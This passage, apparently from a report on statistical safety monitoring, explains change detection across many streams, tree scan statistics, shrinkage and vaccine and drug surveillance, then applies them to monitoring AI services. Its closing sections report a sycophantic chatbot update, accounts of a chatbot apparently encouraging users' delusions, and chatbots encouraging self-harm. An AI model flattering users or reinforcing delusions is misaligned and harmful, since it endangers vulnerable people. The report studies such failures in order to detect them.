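Part of the loss occurs because e-BH needs the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If a team allows for 1,000 and tests 100, all the evidence limits are ten times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues propose DISCO, a method that uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, the search may use only coarse bands of the evidence to choose what to test next, and it must stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence is strong enough. DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee.

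### Many change detectors at once

An operator who runs a CUSUM or an e-detector on every stream would ideally have a false discovery rate of 5% whenever someone reads the list of alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this is impossible if the charts have a finite average run length. Such charts eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. If someone waits for the first alarm on a healthy system, every alarm on the list is false, so the false discovery rate at that moment is 100%, however long the wait.

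Ranking the charts at every time step with Benjamini-Hochberg still lets false alarms accumulate over time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 streams over 400 time steps and evaluated this method at its first alarm. Its false discovery rate was 5% at each fixed time, but when no stream changed, it raised a false alarm in 91% of runs by the end. When half the streams changed at step 251, its first report was still false 82% of the time on average, mostly because the report came before the change.

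One option is to give up the finite run length. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* describes procedures that control the false discovery rate for every possible set of change times by raising their thresholds over time. The rising thresholds delay the detection of late changes, as a lifetime limit on false alarms does for a single chart.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead allow the error to grow with the length of monitoring. Their measure, *error over patience*, is the false discovery rate divided by the expected monitoring time. To keep the false discovery rate below 5% at any moment within 100 days, the operator sets this ratio to 0.05/100 a day and applies the e-BH rule to the streams' e-detectors. With 10,000 streams, a single alarm then needs an e-detector value of 20 million. Because evidence multiplies from day to day, this high threshold adds only a few days of delay. By Lorden's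 rough formula, if failures in a stream double from ten a day, its e-detector takes about 4.4 days to reach 20 million, compared with 1.8 days to reach the 1,000 that one chart alone would need.

In the simulations, charts that allowed for the 400 steps but not for the 100 streams raised a false alarm in 97% of runs without a change, compared with 3.1% for the e-BH version. The table gives the average number of steps each method took after a change to identify 80% of the changed streams.

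| Method | False alarm, no change | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |
| Bonferroni version | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |

The correction makes detection 38% slower when ten streams change and 13% slower when 50 do. In this setting, the delay is small compared with what the correction prevents, and the correction is most valuable when a bad update affects many groups at once.

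An operator who only needs to know that something has changed can detect it even sooner. Adding up the CUSUMs of all the streams, for example, combines weak evidence from many places into one alarm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* compares several such methods on 100 simulated streams. Some were fastest when one stream changed and others when all of them did, so an operator who can't predict the pattern might run one of each kind. The combined alarm doesn't identify the affected streams, but engineers can start checking recent updates while evidence accumulates in individual streams.

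### Searching every branch of a hierarchy

Failure categories usually form a tree. "Wrong drug dose" may belong to "dangerous medical advice", which belongs to "harmful advice". A new fault could raise the failure count in one narrow category or across a whole branch, and the operator doesn't know in advance which level to watch. The *tree-based scan statistic*, which Martin Kulldorff proposed in 2003 for monitoring deaths from occupational diseases, tests all levels at once.

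For each branch $G$, the method compares the observed number of failures $c_G$ with the expected number $E_G$, given the overall total $C$. If $c_G$ is higher than $E_G$, the branch's score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$c_G\ln\frac{c_G}{E_G} + (C-c_G)\ln\frac{C-c_G}{C-E_G}$$

which is a rescaled form of the one in *Comparison of Data Mining Methods for the Signal Detection*. The branch with the highest score is the most likely location of a change.

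Suppose a tree has 100 narrow categories, each with ten expected failures per period, for a total of 1,000. Four categories of medical advice have 16, 17, 18 and 19 failures. The category with 19 scores 3.2, which is unremarkable because even if no failure rate had changed, at least one of the 100 categories would reach 19 failures in about half of all periods. The branch containing all four categories has 70 failures, compared with an expected 40, and scores 9.6. A branch with 40 expected failures would reach 70 by chance in only about one period in 100,000.

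The method must still correct for searching the whole tree. A computer distributes the 1,000 failures at random according to the expected shares, calculates every branch's score and records the highest. It does this 999 times. If the real maximum exceeds all but nine of the simulated maximums, the p-value is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The simulated data go through the same search as the real data, so no further correction is needed. A Bonferroni correction would be needlessly strict because a branch and its subcategories share most of their failures. In drug monitoring, *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a tree that runs from paralytic ileus, a single diagnosis, up to all diseases of the digestive system.

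*Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* describes a further version that also searches over time. It tests many possible risk periods after a vaccination together with all the branches, so nobody has to guess when harm would appear. An AI operator could use it after an update to look for failures that cluster in the first hours, the first week or any period in between.

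Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, found 44 studies of tree-based scanning, all in medicine and public health. They report that small samples can leave some categories with no background cases, which can lead to too many false alarms. This weakness would also matter for rare AI failures, so the expected counts should come from a long baseline period. The scan adjusts for only one search, so an operator who repeats it every day needs a further correction.

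### Borrowing strength for small groups

The smallest groups tend to have the most extreme failure rates. A group with 100,000 messages and one expected failure will have four or more by chance 1.9% of the time. Among 1,000 such groups, about 19 will seem to have at least four times the normal rate, and they will fill the top of any ranking by failure rate.

*Partial pooling* corrects for this by combining a group's own data with what is typical of similar groups. A common version calculates each group's rate as if the group had extra data at the typical rate, with more extra data when the groups really differ less. Suppose the typical rate is one failure per 100,000 messages, and the usual differences between groups justify adding four failures in 400,000 messages to each. A group with four failures in 100,000 messages then has an estimated rate of eight in 500,000, or 1.6 per 100,000 instead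 of 4. A group with 400 failures in 10 million messages has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 3.9 per 100,000 because it has enough data of its own. Drug regulators use shrinkage scores of this kind to rank reports of side effects.

Pooling improves estimates on average but worsens them for a small group that really is unusual. If the safety instructions fail in only one minor language, the pooled estimate for that language will stay close to the failure rate in the languages where they work. An operator can make such failures easier to notice by pooling the group with closely related ones, such as the same language in other products, and by showing reviewers the raw count next to the pooled rate.

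### Does correction hide harm to small groups?

All the methods that demand stronger evidence from each stream can miss a large rise in failures in a small language group, yet raise an alarm for a slight rise in a large one. Under Bonferroni's limit for 10,000 streams, a group that normally has 1,000 failures a day has a 95% chance of an alarm on the first day of a 20% rise. A group that normally has one failure a day needs nine in a day to set off the alarm, so if its rate rises fivefold, the chance of an alarm is 7% a day. Without the correction, the small group would need five failures, and the chance would be 56%.

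Most of the disadvantage comes from the shortage of data, though. A single CUSUM takes about 18 days to detect a doubling from one failure a day, and 180 days in a group a tenth of the size. Raising the average run length from 1,000 to 300,000 days to allow for all the other streams lengthens the 18 days to about 33. Similarly, in Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulated counts, a 75% rise often remained undetected after 100 steps in streams that normally averaged one event every seven steps.

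One way to reduce the disadvantage is to divide the error budget unequally among the streams, as long as the operator does so before seeing the data. Suppose the 1,000 streams of the smallest groups receive half of the 5%. A stream that averages one failure a day then alarms at eight failures instead of nine, and its daily chance of catching a fivefold rise almost doubles, from 7% to 13%. The large groups lose little sensitivity, since a stream that averages 1,000 failures a day alarms at about 1,147 instead of 1,143.

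Longer windows help more with moderate changes. The group with one failure a day averages 30 failures over 30 days, and the Bonferroni limit for that window is 58. If the rate doubles, the monthly count reaches the limit 62% of the time, while 30 daily tests would catch the doubling less than 1% of the time. Because the monthly alarm takes a month, the operator should keep part of the false-alarm budget for daily tests that catch sudden large rises. A CUSUM accumulates evidence across days automatically, which makes the choice of window less important.

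These calculations assume an error-free detector. With a real one, the shortage of human reviewers is the tighter limit. In the running example, 2,000 reviews a day spread evenly over 10,000 streams gives each stream one review every five days. At a precision of 0.9%, each stream would have one confirmed failure about every year and a half.

Oversampling small groups therefore makes the largest difference. The language with 0.1% of the traffic has about 1,009 flags a day for the failure in the example, nine of them true. In a daily random sample of 2,000 flags from all languages, about two would come from this language, and a CUSUM of the confirmed failures would need around 1,000 days to detect a doubling. If reviewers read 200 of its flags a day instead, detection would take about ten days. The other languages would lose a tenth of their reviews, and the operator could still estimate the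 overall rate by reweighting the results.

Oversampling can't reveal more failures than the group's traffic contains. At one failure per 100,000 messages, a language with 10,000 messages a day has one failure every ten days, and even a perfect review of every message would take about half a year to reveal that the rate had doubled. For groups that small, the operator has to test the model on prompts written in the language. These tests can find a broken safeguard within hours, but they can't measure how often users run into it.

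## How do vaccine and drug regulators find rare harms?

Some harms from vaccines and drugs are very unlikely for any one patient but almost certain to occur once millions of people take the product. Trials before approval usually reveal the common side effects, and the rare ones appear in general use. Regulators continue to monitor for these in two ways. In *passive surveillance*, they collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. In *active surveillance*, they regularly search the health records of a large, defined population. Either can produce a *safety signal*, a statistical association that warrants investigation but is not yet a finding of harm.

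### Why trials missed the harm from RotaShield

RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, received its US licence on 31 August 1998. Less than a year later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, advised doctors to stop giving it. Some vaccinated infants had developed *intussusception*, in which one segment of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it.

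The trials had shown a hint of the problem. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999, reports five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 controls. The difference was not statistically significant. The vaccinated group made up 68% of the infants, so even if the vaccine were harmless, at least five of the six cases would fall in that group 39% of the time. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the package insert as a possible reaction, and CDC's advisers asked for monitoring after approval.

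Later studies estimated the excess risk at between one case in 5,000 vaccinated infants and one in 11,000, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. At one in 10,000, the vaccine would have caused about one case in all the trials together, with a 37% chance of causing none. The sample-size formula for comparing two model versions also applies to two groups of infants. If about three infants in 100,000 normally develop intussusception in the weeks after their three doses, detecting an excess of one in 10,000 takes almost 100,000 infants per group, and detecting an excess of one in 5,000 takes about 40,000.

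The next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, therefore went through much larger trials. Mini-Sentinel's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants* gives their size as more than 60,000 infants. *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine* (Damlo, 2007) describes a RotaTeq trial of 71,725 infants that showed no significant increase in intussusception within 42 days of a dose.

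Trials of that size could rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's but not a smaller one. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) later linked RotaTeq to about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 first doses. If half the infants in the RotaTeq trial received the vaccine, that risk would have added about half a case. For Rotarix, *Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* found six cases within a week of a dose, compared with 0.72 expected, and estimated 5.3 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants.

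### Reports from doctors and patients

The warnings about RotaShield came through the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC runs with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must pass on every report they receive. Doctors, nurses, patients and patients' families may report any event that a vaccine could have caused. In eight years, VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines. It received ten after RotaShield between December 1998 and early June 1999, and had received 15 by 7 July.

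The 15 cases were not clearly more than would be expected by chance. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June, and at New York's normal rate of intussusception, 14 to 16 infants would have had one within a week of a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. VAERS had only 11 such cases among infants vaccinated before June. But CDC knew that many cases go unreported, and the timing looked suspicious because 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after their first dose. Timing is weaker evidence in voluntary reports than in complete records, because a doctor is more likely to suspect a vaccine given last week than one given two months ago.

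On 16 July, CDC recommended postponing further doses. By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that had begun before mid-August, and reviewers confirmed 98 of them. Publicity had mostly led people to report real cases that had been missed. A control chart of incoming reports would still have shown a steep rise just after doctors stopped using the vaccine.

CDC estimates that about half of the intussusceptions after RotaShield went unreported. For other conditions, the unreported share can be far higher. According to *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (Shimabukuro, 2023), at normal rates about 4,993 people aged 65 and over would have had a stroke or a brief "mini-stroke" within three weeks of 13.7 million doses of Pfizer's updated COVID-19 vaccine. VAERS had 51 verified reports, about 1% of that number. People seldom suspect a vaccine when an old person has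 a stroke, but they do when a three-month-old has a blocked bowel, especially if the package insert mentions it. Regulators therefore can't reliably estimate the number of cases from the number of reports unless they know what share of cases people report.

VAERS also lacks a denominator. It records people who had a problem after a vaccination but not those who had none, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone. Regulators can sometimes get the number of doses from another source, as CDC did for RotaShield, but this doesn't correct for missing reports. The FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which collects reports about drugs, has the same weaknesses.

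### Comparing reports with other reports

*Disproportionality analysis* works without the missing denominator by testing whether an effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The table below uses invented data to show reports about a drug and about all other drugs in a database.

| | Liver failure | Any other effect | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 588 | 600 |
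| All other drugs | 2,000 | 398,000 | 400,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about the drug and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{12/600}{2{,}000/400{,}000} = 4$$

*Real-world safety of Symdeko*, a study of a cystic fibrosis drug, uses a common set of thresholds for a signal. The PRR must be at least 2, there must be at least three reports, and the chi-square statistic must be at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. In the example it is about 27, so the drug has a signal for liver failure.

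The PRR compares shares of reports, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure. If a news story about headaches prompted 600 extra reports about the drug, liver failure would fall to 1% of its reports and the PRR would fall to 2, even though the number of liver failures had not changed. A story about liver failure would raise the PRR. Patients' underlying illness can also distort it, since a drug for hepatitis will attract reports of liver failure even if it works well.

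Ratios based on few reports are also unstable. If a database would normally contain 0.05 reports of an effect for a little-used drug, a single report makes the observed number 20 times the expected number. As with small user groups, drug-effect pairs with little data fill the top of any ranking by this ratio, and the remedy is again partial pooling, also called shrinkage.

The usual shrinkage score is the *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM). It starts from the spread of ratios across the whole database and then updates the estimate for each pair with that pair's own reports. A simplified version adds one report to both the observed and the expected number:

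| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 | 16.8 |

The single report no longer stands out, and the ratio based on 100 reports barely falls. The real EBGM estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data. Analysts often require the lower end of its uncertainty range, EBGM05, to exceed 2. For the liver failure example, the simplified version gives a lower end of about 1.9, so the table narrowly fails this test even though it easily passes the PRR test.

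The rule for combining scores can matter more than the formula used to calculate them. The Symdeko study calculated four scores, two of them with shrinkage, and counted a signal if any one crossed its threshold. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* used the same four methods but gave its highest rating only to signals that passed all of them, and then checked for those signals in a second database. The looser rule misses fewer harms but produces more false signals. Shrinkage reduces only the false signals that arise by chance, and neither rule removes the effect of publicity, which can raise all four scores together.

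### Weekly counts from health records

*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes two delays that persuaded US agencies to build a faster monitoring system. More than 500,000 infants had received the RotaShield vaccine before its withdrawal. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, although some researchers argued that its risk to the heart had been visible up to four years earlier.

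The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC founded in 1990 with four health organisations, links patients' vaccinations to their later diagnoses. In 2005 it began checking new vaccines every week, a process called *rapid cycle analysis*. It covers about 12.5 million people, or 4% of the US population, according to HCSRN (2023), a network of health research centres. The FDA's Sentinel programme, whose pilot was called Mini-Sentinel, uses health plans' records in a similar way.

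Each week the sites send in small tables showing how many people were vaccinated and how many then had a given diagnosis, split by age and sex. Because the records also cover people who stayed well, the Datalink has the denominator that VAERS lacks. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) explains how the team chose the diagnoses in advance. The main ones had to be serious, plausibly caused by vaccination, already reported somewhere and clearly defined. Dizziness, for example, was too vague, and pilot work had suggested that vague outcomes lead to false signals.

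The simplest comparison uses the *background rate*, the rate at which the condition occurs anyway. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis, affects about 1.4 people per 100,000 a year. Lieu and colleagues followed 119,972 doses of a new meningitis vaccine for 42 days each, or about 13,800 years of observation in total, so the background rate would produce an expected 0.19 cases. The Datalink found none, and Davis describes the absence of a signal as timely reassurance after worrying reports to VAERS. The reassurance was weak at that stage, because even if the vaccine had made the syndrome five times as common, there would have been a 38% chance of seeing no cases.

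A background rate from past years can be out of date. In an early test of the system, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the old one, though trials had led the team to expect fewer. This happened because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the years. The result reversed once the team adjusted for that trend.

*Concurrent* comparisons avoid such trends by using other people in the same weeks. Lieu and colleagues compared vaccinated adolescents with others who had a routine check-up but no meningitis vaccine. Strict matching by age, sex, health plan and week would have left half of the vaccinated group without a match, so they loosened the criteria. A more serious problem is that people who accept a vaccine may differ from those who don't. The Datalink's COVID-19 monitoring reduced this problem by comparing, on the same calendar date,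 people vaccinated within the past 21 days with people vaccinated 22 to 42 days earlier. HCSRN notes that people vaccinated early may still differ from those vaccinated later, but less than they differ from people who were never vaccinated.

*Self-controlled* designs go further and compare each patient with the same patient at another time. The analyst collects only people who had the condition and checks whether it came soon after vaccination more often than it should. If the risk period lasts 21 days and the control period 48, a harmless vaccine will have about 30% of the cases in the risk period, since it makes up 21 of the 69 days. Suppose that 45 of 100 cases fall there instead. The relative risk is then

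$$\frac{45/21}{55/48} \approx 1.9$$

Sex, genes, chronic illness and income cannot explain the result, because they are the same in both periods. The result could still reflect the season, if the control period falls in a different part of the winter, or a tendency to postpone vaccination while ill.

### The maximised sequential test

Weekly checks need a test that accounts for repeated looks at the data. The Datalink first tried Wald's test, which compares no increase in risk with a specific increase. Davis describes how the same data on a childhood vaccine led to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the team tested for a 20% increase or a doubling. In an invented example with 200 cases expected and 240 observed, the log-likelihood ratio for a 20% increase is +3.8, enough for an alarm by the limits used earlier for Wald's test. For a doubling it is −34, so the rate is judged normal.

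Martin Kulldorff, who also proposed the tree-based scan statistic, solved this by letting the data choose the alternative. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the derivation for Poisson counts. Let $\mu$ be the number of cases expected so far if the vaccine is harmless and $c$ the number observed. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by $r$, the expected number becomes $r\mu$, and the log-likelihood ratio is

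$$c\ln r-(r-1)\mu$$

Its slope with respect to $r$ is $c/r-\mu$, which is zero at $r=c/\mu$. The best-fitting relative risk is thus simply the observed number divided by the expected one. Putting it back into the formula gives the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT:

$$\text{LLR}=c\ln\frac{c}{\mu}-(c-\mu)$$

The score is set to zero unless there are more cases than expected. With 11 cases observed and four expected, the score is $11\ln 2.75-7$, or 4.13.

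Before they start, the investigators must set the acceptable chance of ever raising a false signal and the number of expected cases at which surveillance ends. For a 5% chance and an end point of 20 expected cases, Kulldorff and Silva give a critical value of 3.628. When four cases are expected, eleven observed cases exceed this value and produce a signal, while ten score only 3.16. A single ordinary test at the 5% level would have needed nine cases. The sequential test needs two more because it lets investigators check the data at any time.

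Ville's inequality doesn't apply when $r$ is chosen after seeing the data, so its threshold of $\ln 20$, about 3.0, is too low for all but the shortest surveillance. The correct threshold rises with the planned length of surveillance, measured in expected cases, from 2.85 for one case to 4.32 for 1,000. With a threshold of 4.32, 11 cases when four were expected would not be enough to raise an alarm.

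The standard test can signal after a single case if fewer than about 0.01 were expected by then, which Kulldorff and Silva consider inappropriate for a product already in general use. Requiring at least six cases lowers the critical value for 20 expected cases from 3.63 to 3.00, because the first five cases can no longer contribute to the test's 5% chance of a false alarm. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the chance of detecting it rises from 92% to 95%, and the signal comes slightly sooner on average. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six cases. A fast signal matters more to them than a short study, since most people who receive a vaccine are outside the monitored population and are exposed to the harm until someone finds it.

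The guarantee covers only false alarms due to chance. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the Poisson version assumes the background rate is known exactly. If the true expected number in the example were five instead of four, the score would drop to 2.67 and there would be no signal. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines the test with a calibration step meant to allow for such errors.

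Lieu and colleagues applied the test to the past RotaShield data, as if the Datalink had been checking them weekly. The score would have crossed its critical value in May 1999, after 16 weeks. VAERS was receiving its first cluster of reports at about the same time, so the active system would have been no faster. But it would have counted cases from complete records, which could have shown at once how large the risk was.

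### Which signals were real

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) provides the best record of false signals. It reviews the Datalink's first three years of weekly monitoring, which followed five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each and produced ten signals. Nine of these turned out to be spurious, and one led to a change in national policy.

Chance can explain only a small part of that. If each of the 25 to 35 tests had a 5% chance of ever raising a false signal, we would expect one or two false signals. Yih and colleagues list the other causes: imprecise background rates, real changes in how common a condition was or how carefully it was coded, unsuitable comparison groups, and wrong diagnoses in the records. They corrected some of these faults and expect others to affect any active system.

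The real signal concerned MMRV, a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. After about 43,000 doses, the Datalink team found twice as many seizures with fever 7 to 10 days after MMRV as when the chickenpox vaccine was given as a separate injection on the same day. In February 2008 the team told CDC's vaccine advisers, who dropped their preference for the combined vaccine.

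*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* repeated the analysis with about twice as many doses. The relative risk was 1.98, with a 95% interval of 1.43 to 2.73, or one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses. Reviewers read 451 medical charts and confirmed that 94% of the recorded seizures were real and 87% involved fever. A version of the self-controlled comparison gave a relative risk of 1.92. Over the full 42 days after vaccination, the relative risk was only 1.3 because the increase was concentrated in four of those days.

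Individual case reports can point to a harm before active systems do. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, such reports in Israel and the US gave the first sign that mRNA COVID-19 vaccines can cause heart inflammation in young men. Comparisons with expected counts then supported this link, as did analyses of health records.

### From a signal to a decision

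When the Datalink raises a signal, its investigators work through a series of checks that Shimabukuro sets out:

1. They look for errors and for missing or late data.
2. They repeat the analysis with other comparison groups and check the background rate.
3. They plot the cases by day after vaccination and use a scan statistic to see whether they cluster.
4. They check whether one site or one group of patients accounts for the signal.
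5. They read medical charts to confirm the diagnoses and dates.
6. They consider a separate epidemiological study.

The CDC and the FDA also compare the result with their other monitoring systems. The stroke signal of January 2023 went through most of this process. In late November 2022, the Datalink found more strokes than expected among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after they received Pfizer's updated vaccine. Pink Sheet's *Reassuring Safety Inquiry But Botched Comms Leads To Mixed Headlines* reports 130 strokes among about 550,000 vaccinated people. The agencies announced the signal on 13 January and continued to recommend the vaccine.

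The Datalink was following 23 outcomes for two vaccines and at least two age groups, with a threshold of 1%, so even one look at all 92 combinations could be expected to produce about one false signal. The estimate also shrank as data arrived, from 1.92 times the comparison rate to 1.26 in April 2023. An alarm tends to go off when chance has pushed an estimate up, so a false or exaggerated effect usually shrinks with more data. By contrast, the MMRV estimate had stayed near 2 when the data doubled.

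Other comparison groups helped identify the likely cause. Compared with people who were eligible for the vaccine but had not had it, recipients had a relative risk of 1.01, with a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.19. Shimabukuro reports that strokes had been unusually rare in the comparison period, days 22 to 42. If that period has 80 strokes when 100 would be normal, an ordinary 100 strokes in the first three weeks will look like a 25% increase. The FDA's monitoring of Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, showed no signal, and neither did the records of military veterans.

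A possible risk remained among people who had received a stronger type of flu vaccine on the same day. Their relative risk was 1.59, just short of statistical significance. An FDA team followed this up in a self-controlled study of Medicare patients, *Stroke Risk After COVID-19 Bivalent Vaccination Among US Older Adults* (2024). The study used days 43 to 90 as the control period, so an odd dip in strokes in days 22 to 42 could not distort the result. Medical News Today's *Early Stroke Scare With Bivalent COVID Vaccines Unsupported by Large Study* (2024) reports that the team found no significantly higher risk after either manufacturer's vaccine. The team did find a small excess in days 22 to 42 among people who had Pfizer's vaccine and a stronger flu vaccine together. But the Datalink had recorded unusually few strokes in that period, so the finding does not confirm the original signal.

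Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024) studied a related risk among patients in Southern California in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*. Computerised diagnoses suggested that people under 65 who had received both vaccines on the same day had about twice the usual risk of ischemic stroke. The increase was no longer statistically significant after the team read the patients' charts, according to *A three-part model for the self-controlled case series design*.

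A regulator may have to act before all this work is complete. When CDC paused RotaShield, the evidence was far from conclusive. In Northern California, vaccinated infants had 5.7 times the normal rate in the week after a dose, but with only three cases among all vaccinated infants, the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota data suggested a similar increase, also from a handful of cases. CDC acted because three imperfect sources agreed and a pause would do little harm, since better data would arrive within months and the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country.

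In October 1999, after two larger studies, the manufacturer permanently withdrew the vaccine and CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation. One study found that intussusception was 37 times as likely 3 to 7 days after the first dose as in unvaccinated infants, and the other found it was 30 times as likely.

How regulators respond to a confirmed harm depends on its size, what the product prevents and the available alternatives. MMRV had an easy substitute, so the CDC could recommend separate injections for the first dose and still let parents choose the combined vaccine. The FDA added a warning about severe uterine bleeding to the labels of certain blood thinners and left them on sale. RotaShield's use ended because it caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants, whereas RotaTeq and Rotarix, with estimated risks several times smaller, stayed on the market.

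## How far does medical safety surveillance carry over to AI?

Most parts of medical safety surveillance have a counterpart in monitoring AI services. Monitoring drugs in general use is called *pharmacovigilance*, and in 2021 Peter Embi proposed the word *algorithmovigilance* for monitoring algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) compares the two fields part by part. Later proposals extend the idea to chatbots and other general-purpose systems.

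| Medicine | AI service | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | User complaints and incident databases | Few users know where to report, and the databases mostly collect news stories |
| Health records of a defined population | Traffic logs | The log covers nearly every exposure but ends with the answer |
| Self-controlled comparison | The same prompts replayed on two versions | Both versions can answer the same prompt, but the replay leaves out the user's later reactions |
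| Rechallenge (giving a drug again) | Running the prompt again | Reruns are cheap and harmless, but the answer varies by chance |
| Standard codes for side effects | Written definitions of failures | Each company writes its own |

In some respects, AI operators have better data than drug regulators. Operators can count total requests from their traffic logs, whereas VAERS doesn't record how many vaccine doses were given. Operators can also give two versions of a system the same prompt on the same day, while a self-controlled study has to compare each patient's data from different periods.

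Rechallenge is also easier with AI systems. Doctors sometimes give a drug again to see whether it caused a reaction. Balendran and colleagues recommend reproducing an AI failure in the same way, then removing one component at a time to find the faulty one. But if a prompt produces the failure only 1% of the time, an engineer needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

Drug leaflets classify side effects by the share of patients affected, so the unit of counting matters when their scale is applied to AI. A side effect is "very rare" if it affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe answers on self-harm, 3.7 per 100,000 answers, would be "very rare" if each answer were counted as a patient. But a user may receive 1,000 answers a year. If the risk were the same for everyone, 3.6% of such users would get at least one unsafe answer a year, which is "common"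 on the same scale. The real share is probably much lower, because most people never raise the subject of self-harm.

### Incident reports as passive surveillance

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of reported AI incidents does not separate how often systems fail from how much people use them and how likely someone is to report a failure. Two large public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw mainly on the news. *AI in Healthcare* (Reiter, 2026) describes their coverage of chatbot incidents as very uneven, because no government requires reports and most people have never heard of the databases.

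Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an AI incident database against complete records. California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the collisions reported to the state from 2019 to early 2025 with the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late news reports, raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant.

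The team also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half the months, although California recorded at least one collision in every month.

Part of the gap exists because the official records include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, so the comparison doesn't show that the database misses the most serious accidents. Even so, the gap is large enough that a control chart of the database's counts would be useless for tracking the collision rate. Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the reports and know the industry can still draw sound conclusions. They identified several turning points this way, but the test wasn't blind because they already had the official figures.

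Complaints are more useful for finding failures nobody has thought to define. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose reporting systems for AI, modelled partly on VAERS. Anyone affected by a system could describe what happened, and the organisation running the scheme would look for patterns and act on them. Their main example is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which users exposed on social media within days. They suspect that likes and reposts worked as crude aggregation by showing that many people had the same problem. Around the same time, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged people's delusions, sometimes over weeks, but these accounts led to no comparable response. One reason may be that OpenAI could undo the update but had no such simple fix for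 the delusions. The delusions were also harder to turn into a popular post.

An outsider who had collected enough complaints about an AI system could use the proportional reporting ratio from drug monitoring. If dangerous medical advice made up 4% of the complaints about a new version and 1% of those about older ones, the ratio would be 4. Calculating it wouldn't require knowing how much each version was used. A single news story could distort the ratio, as it can with drugs, and Dai and colleagues accept a similar limit. An analysis of a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Anyone could have seen this growth almost as it happened, but posts alone can't show what share of users it concerned.

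### An attempt to supply the denominator

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate, from public sources alone, how often chatbots encouraged users or failed to discourage them in US conversations about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When a language model added up the cases described in each entry, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because two of the 2025 entries covered large groups of people or chatbots.

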